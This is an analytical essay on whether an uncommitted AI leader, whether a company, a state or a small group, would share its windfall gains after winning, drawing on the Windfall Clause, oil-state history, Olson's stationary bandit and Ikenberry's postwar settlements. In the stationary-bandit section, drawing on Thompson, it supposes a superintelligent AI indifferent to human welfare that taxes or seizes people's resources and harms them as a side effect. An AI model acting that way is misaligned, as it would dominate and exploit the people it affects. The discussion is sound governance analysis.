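# Why an AI Leader That Made No Sharing Pledge Might Still Share Its Gains After Winning

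## What counts as winning, and what counts as sharing

Advanced artificial intelligence may bring very large gains in wealth and power, and those gains may go to very few. Under one family of proposals, AI companies and governments would promise, before anyone knows who will lead, that whoever does will share with the rest. This promise is called an *ex ante pledge*, and it is easiest to make while every party might still lose.

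A sharing pledge binds only those who make it. Suppose five developers are close to the front, three of them sign, and one of the two that declined pulls ahead. That developer owes the others nothing. It is an *uncommitted winner*, meaning a company, a state or a small group that takes the lead in advanced AI without having promised to share the gains. If it shares anyway, it does so because of its *ex post motives*, the reasons it has to share after winning. On one view, it will have none. The strength of those motives depends a good deal on who has won, how completely, and what the winner would be giving up.

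### Who wins, and by how much

In the simplest case, the winner is a company, which a government can still tax, regulate or take over however far ahead it gets. A state that wins has no government above it and faces only other states. The winner could also be a small group that controls a company or a state, such as a few founders with most of the votes or a ruler's inner circle. What happens to the gains then depends on what those few people want. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), the study behind the best-known pledge, uses "firm" to cover corporations, nations, universities and groups of researchers, but it mostly discusses corporations because they led the field.

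Companies and states are less separate than they seem. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), an analysis of how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, notes that the US government could buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent, or could become more closely entangled with them. Foreign governments may also assume a link where there is little. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at Go, Chinese military researchers saw the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If a company wins, other countries may therefore treat its victory as its government's.

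A win can also be more or less complete. The least complete is a commercial lead, in which the winner sells better systems than its rivals and earns far more, while the rivals go on trading, hiring and catching up. Profit is the natural measure of such a lead. O'Keefe and colleagues measured a firm's profits as a share of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy, and described annual profits of around 1% as a windfall. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, made about 0.06%. The state oil company Saudi Aramco was the only existing firm with estimated profits above 0.1%.

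A stronger form of winning is dominance that others can still contest. The winner is ahead in most economic and military matters, but other states still have some means of hurting it or closing the gap. They may have nuclear weapons, allies, or control over something the winner needs, such as part of the AI chip supply chain. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, note that the United States has had to coordinate its chip export controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

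The far end is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder can get its way against all others and keep that position indefinitely. It may not be possible. The holder would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation, especially nuclear retaliation, to below a disastrous level, and Patell and Guest stress that this would require several demanding technical conditions to be met at once. They take their definition from a forthcoming work by Coates, who thinks it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would meet those conditions. A large lead might also be temporary, if rivals catch up in AI or find some other strategic advantage. A lead that rivals can outlast counts only as contestable dominance. Still, a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may act before that happens, even if the expectation is wrong.

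### What a winner can give

*Benefit sharing* means giving others money, access to AI systems, or the resources to build them. The three parts of that definition come from Dennis and colleagues, whose report appeared at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, and who sort the options by their place in the making of AI:

- **Development resources** are computing power, data, technical talent, and knowledge of how to train models.
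- **Access** means use of the finished systems, through applications, through interfaces that let other people's software call a model, or through models that anyone can download.
- **Financial proceeds** are a portion of company profits or of tax revenue, which companies could pay out directly or a public body could collect and redistribute.

Money is the most flexible of these because the recipient can spend it on AI or anything else. Access can be worth little to people who lack the means to use it. About a third of the world's population has no reliable internet connection, and in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Development resources are the most useful to a country that wants to build its own systems, but a winner will be most reluctant to share them because they can turn the recipient into a competitor.

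The options also differ in how easily the winner can stop sharing. If it provides access through an interface, it can switch that access off at any time. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that runs its public services on foreign AI could then be threatened with disconnection unless it adopts the policies the provider wants. A model that people have already downloaded is practically impossible to recall. The winner also can't take back money it has already paid, but it can still withhold next year's payment.

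Sharing means that the winner gives up something it could have kept, at least for a time. Ordinary trade does not count, even when it spreads the benefits widely. Streaming and software companies charge less in some poorer countries because that earns them more, and AI systems may spread in the same way through the market alone.

*Power sharing* goes further by giving others a lasting say in decisions, or a lasting stake in resources, that the winner cannot easily take back. A yearly cheque to foreign governments, however large, is benefit sharing, while giving them voting shares that the winner could not take away would be power sharing. Some proposals lie in between. Dennis and colleagues describe a scheme in which a public entity, or a group of governments, buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends internationally. The fund would own a lasting stake, but how much say the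 recipients had would depend on who ran the fund.

In the work on relations between states, the closest idea to power sharing is what Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. They ask how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not "trample" them, meaning threaten their survival as countries. A public vow gives a country more to lose by breaking its word. A foreclosure guarantee is an action that makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible, even if Washington later changes its mind. This is narrower than power sharing, because it protects others from the winner without giving them any of its wealth or a say in its decisions. But it is just as irreversible, and this makes both much harder to obtain than money, since a winner can give away a great deal of money and remain as powerful as before.

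### The Windfall Clause

The standard example of an ex ante pledge is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A firm that signs is contractually bound to donate part of its profits if they reach an unprecedented scale. The contract is with a "distributor", a body that receives the money and spends it for the common good or passes it on.

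The firm owes more as its profits rise, in brackets like those of an income tax. The rates below are the proposal's illustration, not a final design. The last column is calculated from them.

| Yearly profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on profits within the bracket | Share of all profits owed at the top of the bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
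| 1% to 10% | 20% | about 18% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | about 47% |

A firm whose profits equal 2% of gross world product would owe nothing on the first 0.1 percentage points, 1% of the next 0.9 points and 20% of the last full point. Its total would be 0.009 + 0.2 = 0.209% of gross world product, or roughly a tenth of its profits. In a dollar example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a signatory that earned $5 trillion in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars), would owe about $24 billion from the second bracket and $464 billion from the third. It would pay about $488 billion in total and keep some $4.5 trillion.

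The low rate in the second bracket is close to what a typical large American company already gives to charity, so it costs a signatory little. It also starts the payments while the stakes are still small, and a firm that has paid for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound. The total payment rises smoothly, so a signatory always keeps more by earning more.

The case for signing depends on a windfall being unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that because this keeps the expected cost low, American corporate law allows directors to accept the obligation in return for better relations with employees, customers and governments. Even the most profitable company in the world was several hundred billion dollars short of the 1% threshold, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has promoted a related "Windfall Trust".

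Cheap as it was, no AI developer appears to have signed by late 2026. Metaculus' *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020), a question on a forecasting site, ran until January 2025 and resolved as "No". (Signature might not settle things either: *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* makes the case that the law lacks satisfactory remedies against a developer that breaks the contract.)

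OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one of two companies that have adopted something related. It started commercial operations with a cap on returns to shareholders, and anything above the cap was to go to its non-profit parent. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to distribute profits above a threshold, and OpenAI was already planning to drop its cap. A restructuring in October 2025 gave the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary equity instead. TelecomTalk reports that the company valued that stake at about $130 billion, and the foundation will receive more shares if OpenAI reaches a valuation milestone. The foundation also announced a $25 billion commitment to health and to resilience against disruption from AI, which Nolan (2025) reads as partly an attempt to soften objections to the restructuring.

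Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, came closer to a share that grows with success. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. But Anthropic wholly owns the fund and its board decides whether to make the increases, whereas under the Windfall Clause an outside distributor could demand payment. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) quotes the accounting scholar Brian Mittendorf, who saw the October announcement as more an intention than an act. That judgement needs some revision, because by the time Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it had put 846.8 million shares into the fund, worth about $74 billion a few days later, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes,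 2026). It had still announced no timetable for paying anything out.

So being uncommitted is a matter of degree. If OpenAI or Anthropic came out far ahead, part of its gains would already be committed. The rest, along with anything the company or its owners could still withdraw, would be as uncommitted as the gains of a company that had promised nothing.

### Gifts, threats and taxes

When a winner gives up some of its gains, that doesn't always show a motive to share. Suppose a company makes windfall profits and sends a tenth of them abroad. If its owners want to help, or hope for customers and goodwill in return, the money is a voluntary gift. If a legislature is drafting a bill to take a third of the profits, and the company gives a tenth because that looks cheaper, the money is a gift to head off a threat. If the legislature has already passed a law that sends the tenth abroad, the money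 is a tax.

*Ex post motive* here covers voluntary gifts and gifts that head off threats. It excludes taxes and *expropriation*, in which a government takes the winner's assets or profits by seizure, forced equity or special levies. The test is whether the winner could have refused and kept the gains for the time being. A company that shares its gains to head off a bill meets this test, because it could have gambled that the bill would fail. Once the bill is law, the company can refuse only by breaking the law, so sharing that the law requires doesn't count. A voluntary gift can be self-interested. For example, a state that offers cheap AI in the hope of diplomatic support is still giving voluntarily, because it could have kept the AI.

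In practice the boundary is often hard to see from outside. O'Keefe and colleagues list protection from excessive taxation and expropriation among a firm's reasons to sign the Windfall Clause, and they compare the clause's upper brackets to a second layer of taxation. So a firm can make a pledge to head off taxes or expropriation that nobody has yet threatened.

The category also depends on who counts as the winner. Suppose the United States taxed its AI companies and spent the revenue on foreign aid, which is one of the routes that Dennis and colleagues consider. The country would be making a gift, which is the kind of sharing that needs explaining if the country is the winner. But the companies would only be paying a tax, so if a company is the winner, we can't infer anything about its motives from the outcome.

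Finally, threats give a winner less reason to share as its victory becomes more complete. A company with a commercial lead is still subject to a legislature. A state whose dominance others can contest answers to no legislature, but its rivals may arm or combine against it, and it may share to calm them. The holder of a decisive strategic advantage has, by definition, nobody to fear, so any sharing would be voluntary. A small group that controls its own government is close to that position at home, whatever its standing abroad.

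## The case that winning removes the reasons to share

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe a period when AI speeds up research, including research on AI itself, and leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. They suggest that before then, the United States and China could make a binding agreement that the winner would respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. But once superintelligence exists, they write, "there will no longer be incentive for the 'winner' to share power."

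They expect the same within a country. Today almost every American might agree that no small group should be able to seize the government. As it becomes clearer who stands to gain from AI, those people will work harder to keep and extend their power, and restrictions will then come too late.

MacAskill and Moorhouse spend only a few lines on the claim, but two arguments support it. The first is that sharing is a kind of insurance, which has no value to a party that can no longer lose. The second is that the powerful look after people they need, and AI could end that need.

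### Sharing as insurance

A country that might lose has a good reason to agree to share, because the agreement protects it if it does lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a sure 20% of the world's power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20% chance of all of them. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) works out an example with numbers. (Forethought is a research organisation that also published MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, so the two are not independent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.)

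In the example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will get 10,000 units, and the loser will drop to 1. Alternatively, they can agree in advance to take 5,000 each.

The choice depends on how much each extra unit matters. Forethought assumes that, for both countries, every tenfold increase in what they control adds the same value, so r units have a value of log₁₀(r). One unit has a value of 0, 100 units a value of 2, and 10,000 units a value of 4. The gamble has an expected value of ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, the same as 100 units for certain. Either country should therefore accept any guaranteed amount above 100 units, and the agreement offers 5,000.

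Suppose that one country pulls ahead, and both countries agree that its chance of winning is p. Its gamble has a value of 4p, the same as 10⁴ᵖ units for certain. It will reject any deal that gives it less, so it will concede at most 10,000 − 10⁴ᵖ units. The table applies this formula to a range of odds.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least it will accept (units) | Most it will concede (share of the total) |
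|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 99% |
| 80% | 1,585 | 84% |
| 90% | 3,981 | 60% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 37% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 9,908 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0% |

An even split has a value of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.7. Gambling has a value of 4p, where p is the leader's chance of winning, so the leader does better by gambling once p passes about 92%. At 99%, it would concede at most 9% of the total, and probably less, because its rival's 1% chance is worth only about 1.1 units and the rival would accept almost any offer. At 100%, the leader has no risk to insure against, so it concedes nothing.

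Delay also tends to shrink what the two sides can gain from a deal, even if the odds might swing back. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 90%, and tomorrow's news will move it to either 99% or 81%, with equal probability. Today, after each side has received the least it would accept, a surplus of about 60% of the total is left to bargain over. Tomorrow the surplus will be 9% if the leader's chance rises or 83% if it falls, an average of 46%. A move towards certainty always shrinks the surplus more than an equal move back would enlarge it. Forethought adds that if the two sides always divided the surplus in the same way, the trailing side would want to settle early and the leader would have reason to hold out. The trailing side could still get an early deal by offering the leader more of the surplus, but a leader may become reluctant to share long before it has won.

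States usually have reasons to keep their agreements, such as their reputation and the threat of sanctions. Forethought argues that these would not matter to a power that could gain a decisive strategic advantage by breaking its word, so an early deal would need some means of enforcement.

The zero in the last row of the table comes from the assumption that each country values only its own resources. The example therefore doesn't cover a winner that cares about other people or about what they think of it. It does show that one motive for sharing, the wish for insurance, disappears once there is no risk of losing.

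The numbers also depend on how much each side values extra resources. If every unit mattered equally, the gamble at 50-50 odds would be worth about 5,000 units, and neither side would gain from an equal split, even at the start. Economists use an index of relative risk aversion to measure how quickly extra units lose value. It is 0 in this case and 1 in the logarithmic one. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that most people's index is above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. Those figures describe how ordinary people feel about their own wealth. A ruler with an unlimited project, such as settling other star systems, might value the last unit nearly as much as the first, and would then have little interest in insurance at any odds.

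However, the leader loses this motive to share only if it is extremely sure of winning. At 99.9% confidence, it would still concede up to 92 units, nine times what its rival controls today, provided it could trust the rival to share if the rival won instead. A state whose dominance others can contest will rarely be that confident, so the sceptical claim holds in full only for a winner with a decisive strategic advantage.

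MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a reason to cooperate besides insurance. Advanced AI could make the world so much richer that a modest share of a well-managed future would exceed anything a country could win by fighting for a larger share. Their argument concerns rivals that are still competing, and after a victory it would apply only if the winner still needed other people's help to get rich.

### People the winner no longer needs

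Governments and companies treat people well partly because they need them. A state funded by taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because educated and secure workers earn more. A company pays well when its skilled staff could leave. People can also threaten a government's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI did most work better and more cheaply than people, people would lose their leverage as workers, and AI-run surveillance and weapons could take away much of their ability to threaten a government. The expected result, in which those who hold power lose their reasons to invest in everyone else, is called the *intelligence curse*.

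The name is modelled on the *resource curse*, the tendency of some countries with great natural wealth to end up with worse governments or poorer people than countries without it. A *rentier state*, which lives on income from oil or another resource instead of taxing its people's work, can stay solvent however little they earn. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments living on taxes from AI capital would likewise lose their incentive to look after citizens, so they should pass a tax on AI use before that happens. An ex ante pledge follows the same reasoning, since it commits an AI developer to sharing before winning can remove its reasons to share.

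AI could have a stronger effect than oil. Oil eventually runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries. An oil state also still needs engineers, officials and soldiers, all of whom AI might replace.

The record of oil states supports part of this argument. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviewed the research and found strong evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps trigger violent conflict in poorer countries. No country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully moved from authoritarian rule to democracy since 1960. Some sceptics suspect that bad government leads to more oil production, rather than the reverse. Ross answers that badly governed countries attract less exploration, which would tend to make a resource curse harder to detect. But the effects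 on authoritarian rule and conflict appeared only after the 1970s, and scholars still disagree about the conditions that produce them.

These findings are about who rules and how, and it is less clear whether oil rulers also neglect their people. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea, two poor countries that came to earn similar amounts from natural resources, a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* counts Oman among the states where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with its fall in child mortality.

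Most earlier studies found that oil is associated with lower spending on health and education, or with worse results. But Eibl and Hertog point out that most of these studies compared oil states with other countries of the same income. Oil can raise a country's measured income long before it has the schools and hospitals of countries that grew rich in other ways, so the comparison makes oil states look worse than they are. A few studies that tried to correct for this found that oil improved people's lives on average.

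Oman's generosity was a response to rebellion. In 1968, with oil revenue already growing, Sultan Said's budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. Said thought schooling encouraged revolt, and told British diplomats that Britain had lost India by educating its people. By then Marxist rebels in the south aimed to take over the whole country, and a second movement soon began organising elsewhere. In July 1970 Said's son Qaboos deposed him with British backing. The number of schools rose from 3 that year to 68 by 1973.

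Eibl and Hertog then looked for the same pattern worldwide. In the 15 years after a mass movement threatened to take over the central government of an oil state, secondary-school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil states that faced no such threat. The evidence on primary schools was mixed, and separatist movements had no consistent effect.

So rulers who do not need their people's labour may still share with them out of fear. This is an exception to the economic half of the intelligence curse, but it offers little reassurance if AI also removes the fear. Omanis gained because they could plausibly overthrow the sultan, and a winner whose AI could detect and defeat any rebellion would not face that threat.

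Norway is a different kind of exception. It saves its oil revenue in a public fund worth well over a trillion dollars, and no rebellion forced it to. When it found oil, it was already a stable democracy with capable and mostly honest officials, so voters had a say over the money from the start. Ross finds mixed evidence on how oil affects existing democracies. It may strengthen those that are already rich and well governed and weaken the others. If something similar is true of AI, a well-governed democracy might share a windfall among its citizens without any pledge. But Norway's fund belongs to Norwegians, and foreigners have no vote in the winner's elections. The winner may also never have depended on most of them.

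### The stationary bandit

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) gives a reason why even a selfish ruler with no rivals might want his subjects to prosper. In China in the 1920s, Olson notes, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people of his territory heavily, yet most of them seem to have preferred him to the roving bandits he suppressed. A roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since the next gang would take it. A *stationary bandit*, who settles down and tolerates no other thieves, will rob the same people again next year, so he takes only part of what they produce to give them a reason to keep producing. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle.

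Olson calls this an *encompassing interest*. The larger the ruler's share of a society's income, the more he gains when it prospers. A ruler who collects a third of all income will spend an extra dollar on public order or roads if it raises national income by at least three dollars, because he gets at least one dollar back. But he will also keep raising taxes until any further increase would reduce his own revenue. If that point comes at a tax rate of one-third, the last dollar he collects shrinks national income by three dollars, and he breaks even. A democratic majority would stop sooner, because its members also earn income in the market and would lose some of it.

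*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the idea to a superintelligent AI that does not value human welfare and wants zinc that people own. If people can move to a rival AI's territory, competition limits what each AI takes. If they are trapped with one AI that they cannot punish, it can buy the zinc, steal all of it or tax it. It never buys, because taxing always brings it more. Whether it taxes or steals depends on how patient it is.

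Let S be what the AI gains in the first year by taking everything, and s the smaller amount it can take in each later year from people who have lost their reason to produce. Let T be the yearly proceeds of a tax that leaves them enough to carry on. If the AI values next year's zinc at a fraction δ of this year's, it does at least as well by taxing when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Stealing brings in 60 more than taxing in the first year and 30 less in each later year, so the AI should tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

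### Restraint without gifts

Human winners die, lose office and fear coups, so they are less certain to be patient. In Olson's account, a ruler who cares only about the next year will seize any asset worth more than a year's tax on it, and so becomes a roving bandit again. A chief executive or president may expect only a few more years in charge. A complete victory might lead a ruler to plan further ahead by making his position secure, but it would not settle who came next, and Olson thinks dictatorships are especially prone to succession crises.

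The winner must also be able to collect something from the people it spares. A state can tax its own citizens, but its interest in foreigners' prosperity is much weaker unless it dominates them or trades with them heavily. A company can't tax anyone, but it sells more when its customers are richer, so a company that supplied a large part of the world economy would have something like an encompassing interest in that economy. That might lead it to charge poorer customers less or help them get started, although much of this would be ordinary trade.

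Even where the model fits, it explains why the winner would take less from others, but not why it would give them anything. Thompson's AI leaves people part of the zinc they produced. Nothing in the model leads it to share what it makes on its own, and those are the gains in question for an uncommitted AI winner. Olson's ruler comes closer to sharing when he provides public goods, since he gives something up for a time. But he stops when spending another dollar would no longer bring a dollar back.

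Thompson suggests that a dominant AI might even limit its own power, such as by fixing its tax rate, because people who trusted the limit would produce more. Some human rulers have done this. Olson is more doubtful, because no court can hold an autocrat to his promise, so his subjects never fully believe it. He argues that when power sharing arises without outside pressure, it is because no leader or group can overpower the rest. His example is England in 1689, after civil wars that had produced no lasting winner. An AI leader with a decisive strategic advantage could overpower the rest, so Olson's condition would not hold.

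The larger difficulty is that the whole argument requires other people to produce something the winner wants. Thompson defends this with *comparative advantage*. Even if an AI could mine zinc better than people can, its computing power might be worth more for designing nanomachines, so it would gain by leaving the mining to people. The reasoning is sound, but it does not guarantee that people's work will be worth much. If the winner can cheaply build another machine to do the mining, it loses little by doing without the miners.

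Suppose that S, T and s in the earlier example are all a thousand times smaller. Thompson's condition still holds, because every term in it shrinks equally, so a patient ruler would still rather tax than steal. But the tax now brings in 0.04 units a year instead of 40, and the land and electricity that the miners use could easily be worth more than that to the winner. Schools and roads would no longer pay for themselves either, which is the problem that the intelligence curse describes.

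Withholding work would not help people against an AI that had no use for what they produce. Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. If people refuse to produce more than they need to survive, the AI has almost nothing to steal, and a patient enough AI will pay them in advance for a surplus. This works only while the AI values the surplus. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient AI would have little reason to rob people, but it might do them great harm as a side effect of its own projects. Thompson suggests that people might then be able to pay it to do less harm, which would transfer wealth from the weak to the strong.

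## The case from security and legitimacy abroad

A winner that has no use for what other people produce may still need them not to resist. Other governments can withhold cooperation, arm themselves, sabotage data centres or ally against the leader, all of which would do it some harm even if it would win a fight. So a prudent winner might share out of self-interest. Gifts could calm the states most able to hurt it. They could also bring it *legitimacy*, meaning that others accept its power as rightful and comply without being forced or paid each time.

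### Consent as a cheaper way to rule

The best-known argument from legitimacy comes from research on peace settlements. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) examines what leading states do with the power they gain from a major war, focusing on the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. Ikenberry calls this new power a "windfall" and gives the victor three options. It can dominate other states and win every later dispute by strength. It can withdraw and leave them to themselves. Or it can build a lasting order that weaker states accept, provided it convinces them that it will neither dominate nor abandon them.

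To win over weaker states, the victor accepts limits on its power. It joins institutions whose rules also bind it, consults weaker states, and takes less from them than it could right away. In return, they commit to arrangements that favor the victor and may outlast its strength. Ikenberry likens the result to a constitution. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because the winner can't use one victory to take everything, and weaker states can accept a leader for a similar reason.

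A victor can govern with less effort if it agrees on rules with other states. Ikenberry (2005), in *Power and liberal order*, points out that a dominant state will win most one-to-one negotiations but must spend effort on each of them. Agreed rules secure most of the same results without the daily bargaining. After the United States invaded Iraq without its main NATO partners, it had no treaty obligations to call on when it wanted more troops, and had to persuade governments one at a time.

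The bargain appeals most to a leader that expects its power to fade, since rules written today can protect it when it is weaker. Suppose a leader could extract an extra 10 units a year by ignoring the rules and expects to lead for ten more years. After that, a successor unbound by rules would take 5 units a year from it for forty years. By ignoring the rules, the leader would gain 100 units and later lose 200, so it does better by following them, if they would also bind its successor. If it expected to lead for all fifty years, it would gain 500 units by ignoring the rules and lose nothing.

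*Equilibrium Trade Regimes* (Carvalho, Monte and Ornelas, 2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model of world trade. In each period the largest economy decides whether trade will run on rules or on power, and chance determines which country is the largest. A country with a moderate lead gains in the short run from power, because it can use its size in negotiations. It will still keep rules it has inherited if leadership changes hands often enough and countries are patient. The rules must also be difficult enough to rebuild that abandoning them does lasting damage, or each leader would choose whichever system suited it at the time. But they can't be so difficult to build that no country would set them up.

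A country that is overwhelmingly ahead, which the model calls a hegemon, instead prefers rules even in the short run, because smaller countries would otherwise expect exploitation and stay out of its trade deals. A bigger lead can therefore produce more restraint, but the smaller countries' refusal matters only if the hegemon wants to trade with them. A self-sufficient AI winner would lose little if they stayed away.

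Ikenberry also expects a victor with a large lead to be more willing to restrain itself. It is more able to give up short-term gains for long-term ones, and weaker states are keener to see its power limited. The strongest victor in the study, the United States in 1945, went furthest in accepting limits on its power. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and new institutions for world trade and finance. But other countries could still erode its lead, whereas the holder of a decisive strategic advantage would not need to protect itself against becoming weaker later.

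Even a victor with the right incentives may fail to act on them. Ikenberry judges that a bargain of this kind was within reach in 1919, and that it collapsed largely because of President Woodrow Wilson's stubborn convictions, clumsy American diplomacy and missed opportunities.

When victors have accepted limits on their power, they seem to have given up no more than they needed to. After 1945 the United States wanted to unite Western Europe, keep communists out of power there and tie Germany to its neighbours. It could not do any of this by force, so it accepted shared institutions. In East Asia it was more dominant and wanted less, so it made separate deals with each country and kept more freedom to act. East Asia also lacked a group of similar-sized states that could form an alliance like NATO. Ikenberry concedes that even in Europe the actual restraints on American policy were minimal.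 In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a review of Ikenberry's *After Victory*, Schweller (2001) doubts that such institutions effectively limit a dominant state at all.

If Schweller is right, the allies mostly received military protection and access to American markets and technology, which is benefit sharing with only a little power sharing. The contrast between the two regions also suggests that a winner shares control to the extent that it wants things it cannot take, and an AI winner might want very few such things.

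The argument also depends on who wins. Ikenberry argues that democracies are better at reassuring others, because foreigners can see how they make policy and can lobby the people who make it. In 1815, by contrast, Tsar Alexander's personal and eccentric diplomacy made Russian commitments hard to rely on. A small group in control of advanced AI could resemble the Tsar more than the American Congress. Even a democracy might lose some of its openness while trying to win. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence, warns that a race would require speed and secrecy, and that the winning project would give its controllers unprecedented power at home.

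A company with only a commercial lead is more exposed to foreign opinion, because it needs permission to sell abroad. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) suggest that India, already OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, might use this leverage to demand access to the most advanced systems and the means to develop such systems locally. Permission to operate is a modest form of legitimacy, but a government can withdraw it, and that would hurt the company.

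### Keeping rivals from combining

Weaker states can also try to bring a leader down, or at least prepare to. In the theory of the *balance of power*, states join forces against any state that grows too strong. Kenneth Waltz, whose version is the most influential, argued that weaker states prefer to join the weaker side because the stronger side threatens them. Stephen Walt amended the theory, arguing that states balance against threats and that power is only one of the things that make a state threatening. A strong state may therefore provoke little resistance if it seems to mean no harm, which gives it a reason to be generous.

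American planners thought this way early on. In 1948 the diplomat George Kennan noted that the United States had about half the world's wealth but only 6.3% of its population, and wrote that the country's task was to keep this disparity without harming its own security. Ikenberry (2001), in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*, reads this as a wish to keep the advantage without provoking resistance.

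The 1990s offered something of a test. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and between 1990 and 1998 the American economy grew by 26%, against 17% for Europe and 7% for Japan. Waltz's theory implied that other states would start to combine against the United States. Instead, both NATO and the alliance with Japan reaffirmed their ties. Ikenberry's explanation is that American restraint, along with the ocean between the United States and the other great powers, lowered what others expected to gain from opposing it. William Wohlforth thought the United States was simply too strong for any coalition to match. (Waltz replied that balancing takes time.)

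If restraint kept the peace, an AI winner should share some of its gains or power to avoid provoking a coalition, but if strength kept the peace, a winner that is far enough ahead can safely keep them. The calm of the 1990s doesn't show which explanation is right, because the United States was both unusually strong and, by historical standards, fairly restrained.

A small example shows why a stronger leader has to share less. Suppose that a leader holds a prize of 100 units and a coalition of rivals could attack. Attacking would use up 5 units of the coalition's resources and win it 50 units with probability p. An attack is therefore worth 50p − 5 to the coalition, and it will accept any offer above that. The leader has to offer about 15 units at p = 0.4, about 5 at p = 0.2, and nothing at p = 0.1. The table adds one attack that uses fewer resources and one that uses more.

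| Chance that the attack succeeds | Offer needed if attacking costs 1 | Offer needed if attacking costs 5 | Offer needed if attacking costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 19 | 15 | 5 |
| 20% | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

If an attack costs the rivals 5 units and has a 10% chance of success, the leader would lose 5 units on average from an attack, plus any damage from the fighting. But it doesn't need to give the rivals anything to prevent one, because they would gain nothing on average by attacking. How much the leader shares depends on what its rivals could profitably do, not on what they need.

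The leader's motive to share depends as much on what rivals would lose by attacking as on their chance of success. If rivals could sabotage computers or power supplies at little loss to themselves, the leader would have a motive to share even when each attempt was likely to fail. If AI made the leader's defences so good that any attack would ruin the attacker, the motive could disappear even while rivals still had a fair chance of success. A winner that wants security can therefore spend its gains on gifts or on defences, and gifts will not necessarily provide more security for the money.

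The leader may also be able to split the coalition. Suppose three equal rivals have a 40% chance of success if they attack together, and the attack is worth 15 units to them, or 5 each. If one drops out, the other two have only a 20% chance and will settle for 5 units between them. The leader can then keep the peace for a little over 10 units instead of 15, by paying the first rival slightly more than 5 to stay out and the other two a total of 5.

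In a 2005 article, Ikenberry describes a real strategy of this sort, which he calls "hub and spoke". The leading state makes a separate deal with each country and rewards those that cooperate. Singapore, for example, supported the American war on terrorism and received a trade agreement. Ikenberry notes that a coalition able to threaten the United States would have pushed it to compromise, but that no such coalition was available after the Soviet Union collapsed.

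### Why the danger peaks before the lead is secure

The example so far treats p as fixed, but a leader in AI may be growing stronger by the month. Such growth can lead to *preventive war*, in which a state attacks a rival to stop it from becoming too strong to resist. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explain such wars as a failure of commitment. Both sides would be better off with a deal, but the rising side can't bind itself to honour the deal once it has risen.

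Suppose the coalition's chance of success is 40% this year and will be 10% next year, and an attack again costs 5 units. Attacking now would gain it an expected 15 units. The leader sincerely offers to pay it 15 units next year instead. But the coalition knows that it will have no reason to attack next year and that the leader will then be free to pay nothing, so only a payment made now can dissuade it from attacking.

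That may be more than the leader has now, because most of the gains from AI could lie in the future. If the leader can spare only 10 units today, the coalition will attack, even though it knows exactly what the leader wants and can do, and fighting leaves less for everyone. Patell and Guest cite Powell's work for the general result that a shift in power can turn bargaining into war between fully informed states.

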